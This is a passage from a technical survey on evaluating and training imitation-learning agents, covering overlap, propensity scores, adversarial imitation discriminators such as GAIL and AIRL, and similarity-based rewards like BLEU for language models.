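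To avoid this, untreated people must outnumber treated people at every value of the features, not just overall. Otherwise, the matching uses up every untreated person in some region. The remaining bias is the share of treated people in that region multiplied by the difference between the two groups there in their average outcome without treatment. The variance may still shrink to zero, so a large study could give a precise but wrong answer.

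Even the ideal distance does not prevent this. Sävje gives an example where the true effect is 1 and the researcher matches on a perfect prognostic score. Overall, 37.5% of people get the treatment, but the share rises to 75% among those with the highest scores. Matching without replacement then gives an estimate that approaches 1.16. The bias disappears if the treated share is no more than half at every score.

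Minimum distance works like matching with replacement, since any number of the learner's states can share one expert state. Transport resembles matching without replacement. If the two runs have the same number of steps, the plan with the smallest total distance can pair every learner state with a different expert state, and the matching that Sävje studies minimises the same total. Suppose a learner spends 75 of its 100 steps near the start, where the expert spent 25. Transport has to pair 50 of those steps with expert states from later in the task. Those 50 pairs would be errors if we were estimating the value of the learner's states from the expert's outcomes, but in a reward they are useful because they penalise standing still. Transport is therefore worse than minimum distance for estimating value, but better for teaching a learner that explores.

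The two methods are also unstable in similar ways. Sävje explains that, when matching without replacement, changing one untreated person can set off a chain of new matches for many others. With transport, a state's reward depends on every other state in the run. The same move can therefore earn different rewards on different occasions, whereas minimum distance always gives the same state the same reward.

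This comparison is only an analogy, because Sävje's theorem does not cover proximity rewards. The theorem concerns independent people from a fixed population and the average of their recorded outcomes as the sample grows. The steps of a run depend on one another, the policy changes in response to the reward, and a proximity reward uses no outcomes. Transport can also split a state's weight among several expert states. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict how well a policy trained with transport will perform, or to argue for going back to minimum distance.

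The simpler counterpart to time alignment in statistics is to match on time as an additional feature. A robot at its starting position on step 1 has very different prospects from a robot still there on step 100. If the features leave out time, the stage of the task is an unmeasured factor. Segment matching in effect requires a match on relative time before it compares anything else.

But time is only a rough measure of progress. In our example, the learner that started one step late did everything right after that and still lost reward at every later step. A driver who waits for a gap in traffic would have the same problem, since the right moment to go depends on the other cars, not on when the expert went. Dong and colleagues describe the method that Huey and colleagues developed for such cases, which rewards a run for covering the demonstrated states in the right order, even if its timing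 differs from the expert's.

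## Evaluated behaviour that no demonstration covers

Suppose every demonstration is a drive on a dry road, but the system under test also drives on ice. Matching will still pair each icy drive with its nearest demonstration, which may be very close if the developer compares only speed and lane position. Adding road surface to the comparison will increase the distance but won't prevent the match.

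Statisticians define the missing condition, overlap, through the propensity score. Put the evaluated behaviours and the demonstrations into one pool, and let *e*(*x*) be the probability that a behaviour with features *x* came from the system. Overlap requires *e*(*x*) to be above 0 and below 1 for all behaviour that occurs. *Strict overlap* adds a margin η, such as 0.1:

η ≤ *e*(*x*) ≤ 1 − η

The margin matters because an estimate is noisy when few demonstrations cover the evaluated behaviour. If *e*(*x*) is 0.99, each demonstration with those features stands in for 99 evaluated behaviours, so any luck in its outcome counts 99 times. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (2017) that without strict overlap, no method can guarantee that its error shrinks at the usual 1/√*n* rate unless it makes assumptions about how outcomes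 depend on the features.

We need only the upper limit to judge a system. The demonstrations must cover everything the system does, but they can also include behaviour it never shows, such as experts parking when the system never parks. The same one-sided condition is enough for estimating what a drug did for the people who took it. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) states the condition for new decision rules, where the records need only include the actions that the new rule might choose.

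When this condition fails, matching, like regression, still returns an ordinary-looking number, with no sign of the problem. Some other methods break down visibly, such as weighting each recorded outcome by one over the probability of the recorded action. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* that this weighting divides by zero where overlap fails, while a regression extrapolates.

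A moderate propensity score does not guarantee that the demonstrations cover a behaviour either. A classifier trained on the pool may assign a score of 0.5 to a kind of behaviour that neither the experts nor the system has shown. This matters if the developer wants to apply the results to the system's next version. Oberst and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the behaviour must lie in the smallest region that holds nearly all of the pool. Their method describes the covered region in short rules. For a car, a rule might be "dry road and speed below 20 metres per second".

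### More features, less overlap

D'Amour and colleagues show how demanding strict overlap becomes when there are many features. Take two groups of equal size and *d* independent features, each with a variance of 1. Strict overlap then limits the average difference between the two groups' means to

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √*d*

With η = 0.1, this limit is about 2.67/√*d*, so the means can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on average with 100 features, and by 0.027 with 10,000. Strict overlap also means that no classifier can tell the two groups apart with more than 90% accuracy. Requiring only the one-sided condition, the same reasoning gives slightly looser limits of 2.83/√*d* and 94%.

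The limits are tight because small differences add up. Suppose a system differs from the experts by a tenth of a standard deviation in every feature, and the features are independent and normally distributed. The best possible classifier is right 69% of the time with 100 features, 94% with 1,000 and practically always with 10,000, although no single feature looks alarming. (Normally distributed features in fact violate strict overlap whenever the means differ at all, since far enough out, nearly all the behaviour belongs to one group.)

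Correlated features are less of a problem. If all the features are copies of one another, the limit on the average difference stays at 2.67 however many there are. The size of the problem depends on how much information each new feature adds about the source of the behaviour, beyond what the others provide. With η = 0.1 and equal groups, this information cannot exceed about 2.5 bits in total, so with thousands of features, the average feature must add almost nothing.

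The usual protection against unmeasured factors is to measure more, but each added feature may also distinguish the system from the experts. Suppose the developer records the steering signal in fine detail. Human steering has a slight tremor that a program's output lacks, so a classifier could tell whether a human or the system produced almost every drive, and no demonstration would overlap with anything the system does.

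D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing information about group membership from the features while keeping everything that also affects the outcome. A developer could drop the tremor, since it hardly affects whether the car arrives safely, but would have to keep the ice. Dropping the ice would restore overlap in the remaining features, but the dry-road demonstrations would be no better as evidence about icy drives. Overlap in the prognostic score is also enough, as with Luo and Zhu's combinations of features. A developer who knows that value depends only on speed and clearance can therefore ignore gaps in the other features.

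### What match counts and distances reveal

Matching shows how often each demonstration serves as a match and how far the matches are from the evaluated behaviour. Both figures help to diagnose poor coverage.

Lin and colleagues prove that the match counts estimate a *density ratio*, which is how much more common a given behaviour is in one group than in the other. Suppose there are 100 demonstrations and 400 evaluated behaviours, and the developer uses the five nearest demonstrations for each behaviour. That makes 2,000 matches, or 20 per demonstration on average. If one demonstration is among the five nearest for 60 behaviours, the estimated ratio at that point is

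(100/400) × (60/5) = 3

so behaviour of this kind is about three times as common in the system's driving as in the experts'. To see why the formula works, consider the demonstration's *catchment area*, the region in which any behaviour would have it among its five nearest. Each catchment area holds about 5/100 of what the experts do, and this one holds 60/400 of what the system does. Dividing 15% by 5% gives 3.

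With groups of equal size, a ratio of 3 corresponds to a propensity score of 0.75, and a ratio of 9 to a score of 0.9. The estimate is cheap, because it requires no separate estimate of how common the behaviour is in each group. (As with double robustness, *k* has to grow slowly with the amount of data.)

However, Lin and colleagues assume that the system's behaviour occurs only where demonstrations can occur. When that assumption fails, the counts can give the wrong ratio. Suppose the fastest demonstration is at 20 metres per second and 60 of the system's drives are at about 30. All 60 will match the fastest demonstration, which again gives a ratio of 3. The true ratio at 30 metres per second is infinite, since no expert drives that fast, but only the distances show that the estimate is wrong.

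If a demonstration has a large count and the distances are short, cover is thin but real. The estimate is noisy because it depends heavily on a few outcomes, and more demonstrations of the same kind would help. The demonstration could also be a hub. Large distances mean that cover is missing, whatever the counts. The counts may look normal if the uncovered behaviours are scattered in different directions and so match different demonstrations. A demonstration with a count of zero is no cause for concern when judging the system.

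To decide what counts as a large distance, the developer can measure how far each demonstration is from the nearest other demonstration. If that distance is typically 0.5, an evaluated behaviour that is 4 from its nearest demonstration has no real match. This check becomes less sensitive when there are many features, because all the distances are then similar.

### How an agent leaves the covered region

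An agent can start in situations that many demonstrations cover and leave them through its own small errors. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp puts it in a situation that may appear in no demonstration. The robot is then more likely to make another error, which can take it further from the situations demonstrated.

The quadratic growth that Spencer and colleagues cite comes from Ross and Bagnell's (2010) analysis of this *compounding error* in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The growth is quadratic because, in the worst case, each error ruins every later step, which is about half of the task on average.

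*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this quadratic growth, which for years made copying look like a poor method for long tasks, is often avoidable. The argument is about whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state. A developer has 1,000 candidate policies, including the expert's own, and picks one that agrees with the expert throughout 100 demonstrations. A policy that departed from the expert in more than 10% of runs would almost certainly have disagreed somewhere in those 100. We can therefore be 95% confident that the chosen policy will complete at least 90% of new runs without departing from the expert. This guarantee does not depend on the length of the runs.

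The expected loss is then at most the total reward at stake multiplied by the chance of a departure. If the total reward is fixed, the loss doesn't depend on the number of steps, T, and if every step can earn a reward, the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not increase the loss once they scaled the reward to the length of the run.

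This result holds only if the candidates include a policy that acts as the expert does, and the policy uses the same rule at every step. If it could choose among 1,000 rules at each of 50 steps, there would be 1,000^50 candidates, and the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the number of steps. The quadratic growth can also return if the expert acts partly at random.

The argument also fails for continuous actions, because an imitator never reproduces a value such as a steering angle exactly. It therefore departs from the expert at the first step, and its errors can then grow exponentially. The proof in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* uses two systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. An imitator cannot tell the two apart well enough from the demonstrations, and each system's expert would destabilise the other system. A smooth imitator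 that copies closely will therefore go wrong on at least one of them.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that either of two common practices can prevent the exponential growth. In *action chunking*, the policy plans a short sequence of actions and carries it out without looking at the state again. This works if the system settles down by itself, because the policy's reactions can no longer amplify its own errors. If it doesn't, the developer can add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings, so that the demonstrations also show how the expert responds in states just beside its usual path. Zhang and colleagues show that an imitator needs data from around the expert's own states, even though expert data alone already give the best possible coverage by the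 usual definition.

The remedy for causal confusion, in which an expert labels the states that the policy has reached, also makes the demonstrations cover more of the policy's behaviour. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the best-known version, DAgger, in which the developer adds the expert's labels to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to small language models that learn from a larger one to fix bugs in real software. The divergence between the student's word probabilities and the teacher's was measured in situations the student had got into. When the student trained only on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126. In the DAgger version, student and teacher took turns at random, with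 the student acting more often as training went on, and the teacher supplied the right action for every situation. With this method, the divergence stayed at about 0.10. On SWE-bench Verified, a DAgger-trained student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% after training only on the teacher's runs. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

Foster and colleagues' argument probably does not rule out this problem for language models, even though these models choose from a finite list of words. One of the argument's conditions probably fails here, because a small student cannot represent everything that a much larger teacher does.

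These methods are designed for copying, but a resemblance score needs the same coverage from its demonstrations. Noisy demonstrations also help with scoring because some will turn out worse than others, which gives a developer who records the outcomes the variation that the corrections in earlier sections require.

### Coping without more demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing demonstrations, for instance because driving on ice is too dangerous. The developer then has to decide what to do with the behaviour that no demonstration covers.

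One option is a *caliper*, a maximum distance allowed for a match. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, built one into an agent that learns both from the true reward and from recordings of an expert. For each state the agent visits, the method finds the five nearest expert states and discards any that are not similar enough. It picks one of the rest at random and uses what the expert did next as guidance. If none are left, the agent learns from its own experience alone for that state.

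In a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, where the expert scored 95, tightening the caliper from 85% to 97% similarity raised the agent's final score from 126 to 186. A single pixel can mark the player's position in this game, so two states that look nearly identical may call for different actions. But a strict caliper leaves fewer usable matches, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis advise loosening it when expert data are scarce. The agent's score also rose with more data, from 115 with 15,000 recorded steps to 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000.

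Their agent could skip the guidance because it also had a true reward, which a learner with only a proximity reward lacks. If the proximity reward is minus the distance, giving no reward to an uncovered state means giving it zero, the highest reward possible. The agent would then learn to get as far from the demonstrations as it could. If the reward is always positive, zero is the lowest possible, and uncovered states again count as bad. No value is neutral, so the developer has to decide whether leaving the demonstrations is good or bad.

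In evaluation, the developer can leave uncovered behaviour out of the average. Statisticians do this by *trimming*, which removes cases with extreme propensity scores. The average then describes only the covered behaviour. Suppose demonstrations cover 80 of 100 drives, all on dry roads and worth 9 on average, while the other 20 are on ice and worth 1. The trimmed average is 9, but the system's true average is 7.4. The developer must therefore say that the 9 applies only to dry roads. Oberst and colleagues point out that discarding unmatched cases does not by itself describe where the result applies, so their method produces explicit rules that do.

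Trimming can also remove nearly everything. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases left after trimming to a margin of η is at most

(1 − accuracy of the best classifier) / η

If the best classifier is 99% accurate and η is 0.1, at most 10% of the pool remains. If we trim only on the side that matters for judging the system, and the groups are equal in size, similar reasoning shows that at most 18% of the system's behaviours remain.

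Zhao and colleagues avoid trimming by evaluating only modest changes to recorded behaviour. Suppose drivers in some situation brake 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. The developer can estimate what would happen if the odds doubled to 1 to 2, so that drivers braked 33% of the time. If drivers never brake, doubling the odds still gives zero, so the method never evaluates an action that nobody took. It therefore works without overlap, but it evaluates an adjusted version of the recorded drivers, which may be nothing like the system under test.

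An agent can also abstain while it is running. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) compare a policy with several others that fit the demonstrations about equally well. When these policies disagree too much about what to do, the demonstrations do not determine the right action, and the agent stops or hands over to an expert. This method uses disagreement between policies to detect situations the demonstrations don't cover, so nobody has to choose a distance.

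The method was tested in five simulated environments that had been changed after training, for example by making a pendulum 40% heavier. Handing over to the expert closed 51% to 99.8% of the performance gap between the copying policy and the expert. In the original environments, the agent handed over in only 1.6% to 6.2% of runs. Simpler ways of measuring disagreement did about as well in every environment except the pendulum.

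The comparison policies have to be able to disagree, because policies that all extrapolate in the same way give no warning. On a two-legged walking robot, policies trained in the same way as the original recovered 16% of the gap, while policies that Goel and colleagues had also trained to disagree in the new environment recovered 51%. The method recovered nothing when the robot received a single shove at the start, because the later states looked familiar. It needs an expert who can take over at any time, and recordings of the states an expert visits in the new environment. After a large change, the agent may stop in nearly every run.

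The last option is to extrapolate with a model. If the developer assumes that ice lowers the value of every manoeuvre by the same amount, a few manoeuvres recorded on ice are enough to estimate that amount and apply it to the rest. D'Amour and colleagues note that assumptions of this kind allow good estimates with much weaker overlap. But the developer would need the missing demonstrations to test this assumption, and ice probably lowers the value of a sharp turn more than that of driving straight. A developer who will assume only a limit on how fast value changes can use the Lipschitz bound instead, but far from the demonstrations its range may be too wide to be more useful than abstaining.

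## Propensity scores and classifiers that detect expert behaviour

Researchers use the propensity score most often to match cases, and secondarily to check overlap. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, counted more than 141,000 articles that use or mention propensity score matching. AI researchers use much the same quantity as a reward. In one family of imitation methods, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an agent's, and the agent receives a higher reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's, according to the classifier.

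### One number for many features

The propensity score *e*(*x*) is a patient's probability of treatment given the features *x*. Researchers rarely know its true value, so they estimate it, nearly always with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

*Propensity Score Matching* (Wan, 2024) restates two results that Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983. First, among people with the same propensity score, the treated and the untreated have the same mix of features. Second, if comparing people with the same features is enough to estimate the treatment's effect, so is comparing people with the same score. Both results require overlap, and neither protects against unmeasured factors.

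An example shows why one number is enough. Suppose a clinic has records of 200 young smokers and 100 older non-smokers, and doctors gave the drug to 30% of each group, so everyone has a score of 0.3. The treated group has 60 young smokers and 30 older non-smokers, and the untreated group has 140 and 70, so both are two-thirds young smokers.

If we pair every treated patient with a random untreated one, then on average 20 treated young smokers get an older non-smoker as their match, and 20 treated older non-smokers get a young smoker. So 40 of the 90 pairs are bad matches. But if older non-smokers tend to have a blood pressure 10 points higher than young smokers, half of the bad pairs are off by 10 points in one direction and half in the other, so the errors cancel.

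They cancel only in the average, so a developer could use the propensity score to estimate how well a system drives overall, but not to score a single drive. A fast drive with plenty of clearance and a slow drive with very little can have the same score, and the developer then can't infer the value of one from the value of the other.

### Whether tighter matching makes things worse

After matching on the propensity score, a researcher can tighten the caliper, which discards the pairs whose scores differ most. King and Nielsen argue that beyond a certain point this makes the remaining groups less alike, although it ought to make them more alike.

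At first, tightening the caliper removes people who have no real counterpart in the other group. Once everyone left has a similar score, the remaining differences in score are almost unrelated to the differences in features, so tightening it further discards people more or less at random. This does harm because smaller groups differ more by chance. King and Nielsen give the example of a treated group and an untreated group, each made up of one man and one woman. If we remove one person from each group at random, half the time we compare a man with a woman.

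King and Nielsen also simulated 100 datasets with two features and fitted 512 different regressions to each after matching. As the caliper on the propensity score tightened, the 512 estimates of the effect first drew closer together and then spread far apart. When matching used Mahalanobis distance on the features themselves, the estimates kept drawing closer. To imitate a researcher who hopes for a large effect, they took the largest of the 512 estimates each time, and its bias followed the same pattern. In data from two published studies, one on civic education in Kenya and one on sudden cuts in foreign aid, the groups became less alike as soon as the caliper on the propensity score began to tighten.

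Wan replies that these measures mistake chance for bias. A distance is never negative, so pairs that are off in opposite directions cannot cancel in these measures, although their errors do cancel in the estimated effect. Wan simulated 5,000 datasets of 1,500 people with five features. The distance between the two groups' averages was smallest with a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations (of the score's log-odds) and grew as the caliper tightened further, as King and Nielsen would expect. But the signed difference in a feature, averaged over the datasets, stayed near zero, and so did the bias of the estimated effect, even when the regression left out features that mattered. Picking the largest of 512 estimates would give a biased answer even in a randomised trial.

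The two sides agree on what happens to the distances. Wan is right that the extra error is not bias in the usual sense, since it would average out over many repetitions of the study. But a researcher has only one dataset, and as King and Nielsen point out, a caliper that is too tight makes a large error in it more likely. King and Nielsen accept Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorems, and they do not criticise other uses of the score, such as weighting. Wan accepts that matching on the score is usually less precise than matching on the features, but defends it as practical when there are many features. King and Nielsen answer that the score becomes a worse summary of each case as the number of features grows.

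In practice, both arguments favour stopping once the groups are balanced. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* likewise treats a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations as a rule of thumb and recommends setting the caliper by checking the balance of the matched sample. Few researchers seem to do this. King and Nielsen read 230 applied articles and found that researchers went back and forth between matching and checking balance in only 6% of them. A developer who compares two systems on one set of test drives is in the same position as King and Nielsen's researcher, because errors that would cancel over many test sets can still determine the result on one.

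### The discriminator as a propensity model

In 2016, Ho and Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), the best-known method of imitation with a classifier. The agent acts for a while, and a classifier called the *discriminator* trains on the agent's behaviour and the demonstrations until it can tell them apart. The agent then trains to earn a reward that rises with the discriminator's estimated probability that the behaviour is the expert's. These steps repeat, and the discriminator learns to detect whatever differences remain.

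Let D(*x*) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that behaviour with features *x* came from the expert. Let *p*ₑ and *p*ₐ be how often the expert and the agent behave in this way. With equal amounts of data from both, training the discriminator means choosing D to maximise

*p*ₑ log D + *p*ₐ log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*ₑ/D = *p*ₐ/(1 − D), and therefore

D = *p*ₑ / (*p*ₑ + *p*ₐ)

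This is the propensity score for belonging to the demonstrations, or 1 − *e*(*x*) in the notation we used for overlap.

AIRL, a later method by Fu and colleagues, uses the reward log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives log(*p*ₑ/*p*ₐ), the logarithm of the density ratio. The reward therefore depends only on how much more often the expert does something than the agent does, not on whether the behaviour works.

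Suppose an expert who writes solutions to maths problems uses a stock phrase in 40% of them, and the agent uses it in 1%. The expert also takes a correct step that the solution needs in 90% of cases, and the agent takes it in 80%. The reward for including the phrase is log(40/1) = 3.69, and the reward for including the step is log(90/80) = 0.12. The reward for leaving out the phrase is −0.50, and for leaving out the step it is −0.69. Adding the phrase to a solution that lacked it therefore raises the agent's reward by 4.19, while adding the correct step raises it by 0.81.

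*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), which equals log(1 + *p*ₑ/*p*ₐ). It therefore ranks behaviours in the same order, with 3.71 for the phrase and 0.75 for the step. With either formula, a method the expert never uses gets the lowest possible reward, even if it is better than the expert's.

### When matching the expert's distribution is enough

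A good reply to this objection is that the agent is supposed to keep training against new discriminators, rather than one fixed discriminator, until none of them can tell it from the expert. At that point it does everything as often as the expert does. Its average value is the sum of *p*ₐ(*x*)V(*x*) over all behaviours, which equals the expert's average value if *p*ₐ equals *p*ₑ everywhere. The agent then uses the phrase in 40% of its solutions and takes the correct step in 90%. The phrase does no harm, and nobody has had to work out whether the phrase or the step matters.

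For this to hold, V must be the same function for the expert and the agent, so there can be no unmeasured factor like the tail light. The discriminator must be able to detect every difference that affects value. There must also be enough demonstrations to show how often the expert takes each action, since the agent can only match the frequencies in the data. Even then, the agent becomes only as good as the expert.

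Training usually stops before the match is complete, but a partial match still limits how much the agent's average value can differ from the expert's. Suppose value runs from 0 to 1 and the best possible classifier, given equal numbers of samples from the agent and the expert, is right in a fraction *a* of cases. Changing a fraction 2*a* − 1 of the agent's behaviour could then make it match the expert's. Each change alters value by at most 1, so the average values differ by at most 2*a* − 1. If the classifier is right 55% of the time, the difference is at most 0.10, but at 90% the limit is 0.80, which guarantees almost nothing.

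In the maths example, suppose that a solution succeeds if and only if it contains the correct step, and that the phrase and the step occur independently. At first, the best classifier is right 69.5% of the time, almost entirely because of the phrase. If the agent learns to use the phrase in 40% of its solutions and changes nothing else, this falls to 55%. Judged by the discriminator's accuracy, the agent has made most of the progress it needs, but its success rate is still 80%. The agent may well correct the step later, because it is now the only remaining difference. But the order in which the agent corrects its differences from the expert depends on how clearly each one distinguishes them, so an agent that stops early may have learned only the expert's mannerisms.

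Training can also cycle. The agent's best response to the first discriminator is to use the phrase in every solution. The next discriminator is trained on data where the phrase appears in 40% of the expert's solutions and all of the agent's, so using the phrase earns log(0.4) = −0.92 and leaving it out earns a very large reward. The agent then drops the phrase and the cycle starts again. Small training steps reduce this cycling but may not remove it.

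A real discriminator may also fall short of the best possible classifier. If its accuracy is near 50%, either the agent has matched the expert or the discriminator has failed to learn the difference.

### Discriminators that use irrelevant features

Żołna and colleagues found that the problem can get worse as the agent improves. While the agent is clumsy, the discriminator can easily distinguish it from the expert by how it handles objects. Once the agent handles them much as the expert does, the discriminator has to rely on other differences, such as the lighting or the position of an object that plays no part in the task. The agent often cannot change these, so the reward no longer helps it learn and its performance drops.

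Żołna and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms that learned from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. A GAIL agent learned to lift a block but failed when two other blocks lay nearby. In another test, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the agent's. This reduced a GAIL agent's performance, even though they had randomly altered the images in training to make the discriminator less sensitive to such details.

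Their remedy uses the first frames of each run, before the expert or the agent has done anything. If the discriminator can distinguish the expert's runs from the agent's using these frames, it must be relying on something irrelevant, and training then discourages it from using that difference. They also cut the agent's runs short so that its data contained little successful behaviour and the discriminator could keep associating success with the expert. With both changes, the agent reached expert level on all four main tasks and coped with the change of gripper colour. The early frames can reveal only irrelevant differences present from the start, so they would not expose a habit like the stock phrase.

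Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, compare the problem to a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A policy rewarded by a discriminator with this flaw may learn to reproduce incidental features of the demonstrations instead of the expert's behaviour. Their method penalises the discriminator for relying on features whose connection with the expert varies between settings, such as demonstrations from different sources.

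On a simulated four-legged robot, the penalty raised GAIL's average score from 2,163 to 4,291, about the same as the expert's 4,304, although the results varied widely. On a two-legged runner, it raised the score from 942 to 2,353, but the expert scored 9,019. In a simple navigation task, the penalty improved the score in only 16 of the 32 combinations of settings that Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried, which doesn't support the consistent benefit they report.

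### Relabelling by the final answer

A discriminator can use many stylistic cues to tell a language model's text from an expert's. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) try to stop it from using these cues by changing what it learns to tell apart. Their method, R-AIRL, starts with an expert's written reasoning for each question, ending in a final answer.

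The positive examples are the expert's solutions, plus any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert. The negative examples are the model's other solutions, plus copies of the expert's solutions with errors added. For school maths problems, a program adds the errors by flipping plus and minus signs, altering numbers or swapping the final answer with an earlier figure. For medical and general science questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. The positive and negative examples now each include both the expert's style and the model's, so style alone no longer separates them.

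The reward is again log D − log(1 − D). Fanconi and colleagues tried scoring a solution only at its end, at every 15th token (a word or piece of a word), and at every token. The table shows the percentage of problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, that three small language models answered correctly.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's solutions | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
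| R-AIRL, score at the end | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| R-AIRL, score every 15 tokens | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
| R-AIRL, score at every token | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| Reward for correct answers | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

Scoring only the end of the solution beat fine-tuning by about 14 to 16 percentage points. The gains were below 3 points on the medical and general science questions, and on both sets Llama did worse than it did with fine-tuning.

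With a score at every token, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to 38.4%, far below fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues think this happens because the discriminator makes many mistakes about single tokens and the model learns from all of them. They also saw runs in which the reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, which would suggest that training was going well, but the answers showed no lasting improvement. Qwen3-4B did not collapse, and did almost as well with a score at every token as with one at the end.

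To find out which part of the design mattered, they trained a smaller model on GSM8K with and without each part. The model got 31% of the problems right without relabelling by final answer and 56% with it. Adding the corrupted solutions hardly changed accuracy, but it made the reward better at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 without relabelling to 0.54 in the full version, and the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

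Relabelling helps so much because the discriminator changes from a propensity model to one that estimates the probability that a solution ends in the expert's answer. If the expert is nearly always right, this is close to the probability that the solution is correct. In effect, Fanconi and colleagues added outcomes to the data, including bad ones. This requires a task with a short final answer to compare. For such a task, a developer could instead reward the model directly for correct answers, which did better than any version of R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and question set.

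Unlike a check of the final answer, the learned reward can help a developer choose among several solutions to a new question. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 tests. Choosing the most common answer is a stronger baseline. For GSM8K solutions from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, it added 15.6 points, while picking by the learned reward added at most 11.3. A vote weighted by the reward added up to 16.4.

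The reward can also help to locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in each of a set of correct solutions. The reward fell most steeply within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% expected by chance. But the planted errors were altered numbers and swapped operators, much like those the discriminator had trained on, so the reward may be worse at locating mistakes that models make on their own.

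### Comparing answers in pairs

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) keeps the original labels but changes the comparison. Its discriminator, called a critic, is a language model that reasons in words before deciding. It is given a question with two final answers, one from the expert and one from the model in training, and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. The critic isn't shown the reasoning behind the model's answer, so much of the model's style is hidden from it. Because both answers are to the same question, it also can't use differences between questions to identify the expert's.

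On maths problems, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it should declare a tie unless one answer has more than a 55% chance of being the expert's. The model gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie, so its reward is steady when its answer is as good as the expert's. With an ordinary discriminator, the model's reward in that case would depend on guesses.

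The method did better than every alternative that lacked a way to check answers. On puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, a small model trained this way solved 54.4%, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning and 57.7% with a reward for correct solutions. On harder maths, a model with 7 billion parameters got 57.5% right, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative without answer checking and 66.2% with a reward for correct answers. As with R-AIRL, the success on maths may have a simple explanation. A critic that sees the expert's answer can learn to check whether the other answer matches it.

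Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a smaller model that scored 41.3% on the harder maths with the full method. When the critic judged single answers instead of pairs, the score fell to 36.9% and the reward became erratic. Without the option of a tie, the score was 38.6%. It fell furthest, to 35.4%, when the critic trained only on the model's latest answers. The model seems to have cycled through old tricks that the critic could no longer detect, as in the stock phrase example, until the critic called everything a tie. The full method prevents this by taking half of the critic's training examples from a store of older answers.

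The critic's labels still record who wrote an answer, which matters most when the answer can't be checked. Cai and colleagues trained models to write poems from a short description, using published poems as the demonstrations. GPT-5, rather than human readers, judged the results. It preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the published one in 25% of comparisons, against 5.9% when the model was fine-tuned instead. The rewards also fluctuated during training. A critic that learns to recognise published poems may be responding to their quality or to their authors' habits, and its reward does not distinguish between the two.

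## Resemblance to reference answers as a reward for language models

A developer can use a fixed rule, instead of training a discriminator, to compare a model's answer with a reference answer. The rule can count shared words, compare embeddings, or use the probability that the model assigns to the reference.

### How each rule scores an answer

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the reference answer is "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1937". One model correctly answers "It first carried traffic in May 1937". Another incorrectly answers "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1973".

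For BLEU, the shares of the correct answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference are 4/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4. Their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 0.41. The answer has 7 words and the reference has 8, so BLEU multiplies this by a brevity penalty:

exp(1 − reference length / answer length) = exp(1 − 8/7) = 0.87

The result is 0.36. BLEU counts the year as just one word among eight, so the wrong answer gets n-gram precisions of 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5 with no brevity penalty, and scores 0.84.

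The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but if the reference had the embedding (4, 3) and the correct answer had (3, 4), their similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. The correct answer is a paraphrase of the reference, so it should score much higher than it did with BLEU. But the wrong answer may also score close to 1, because changing the year may hardly change the embedding.

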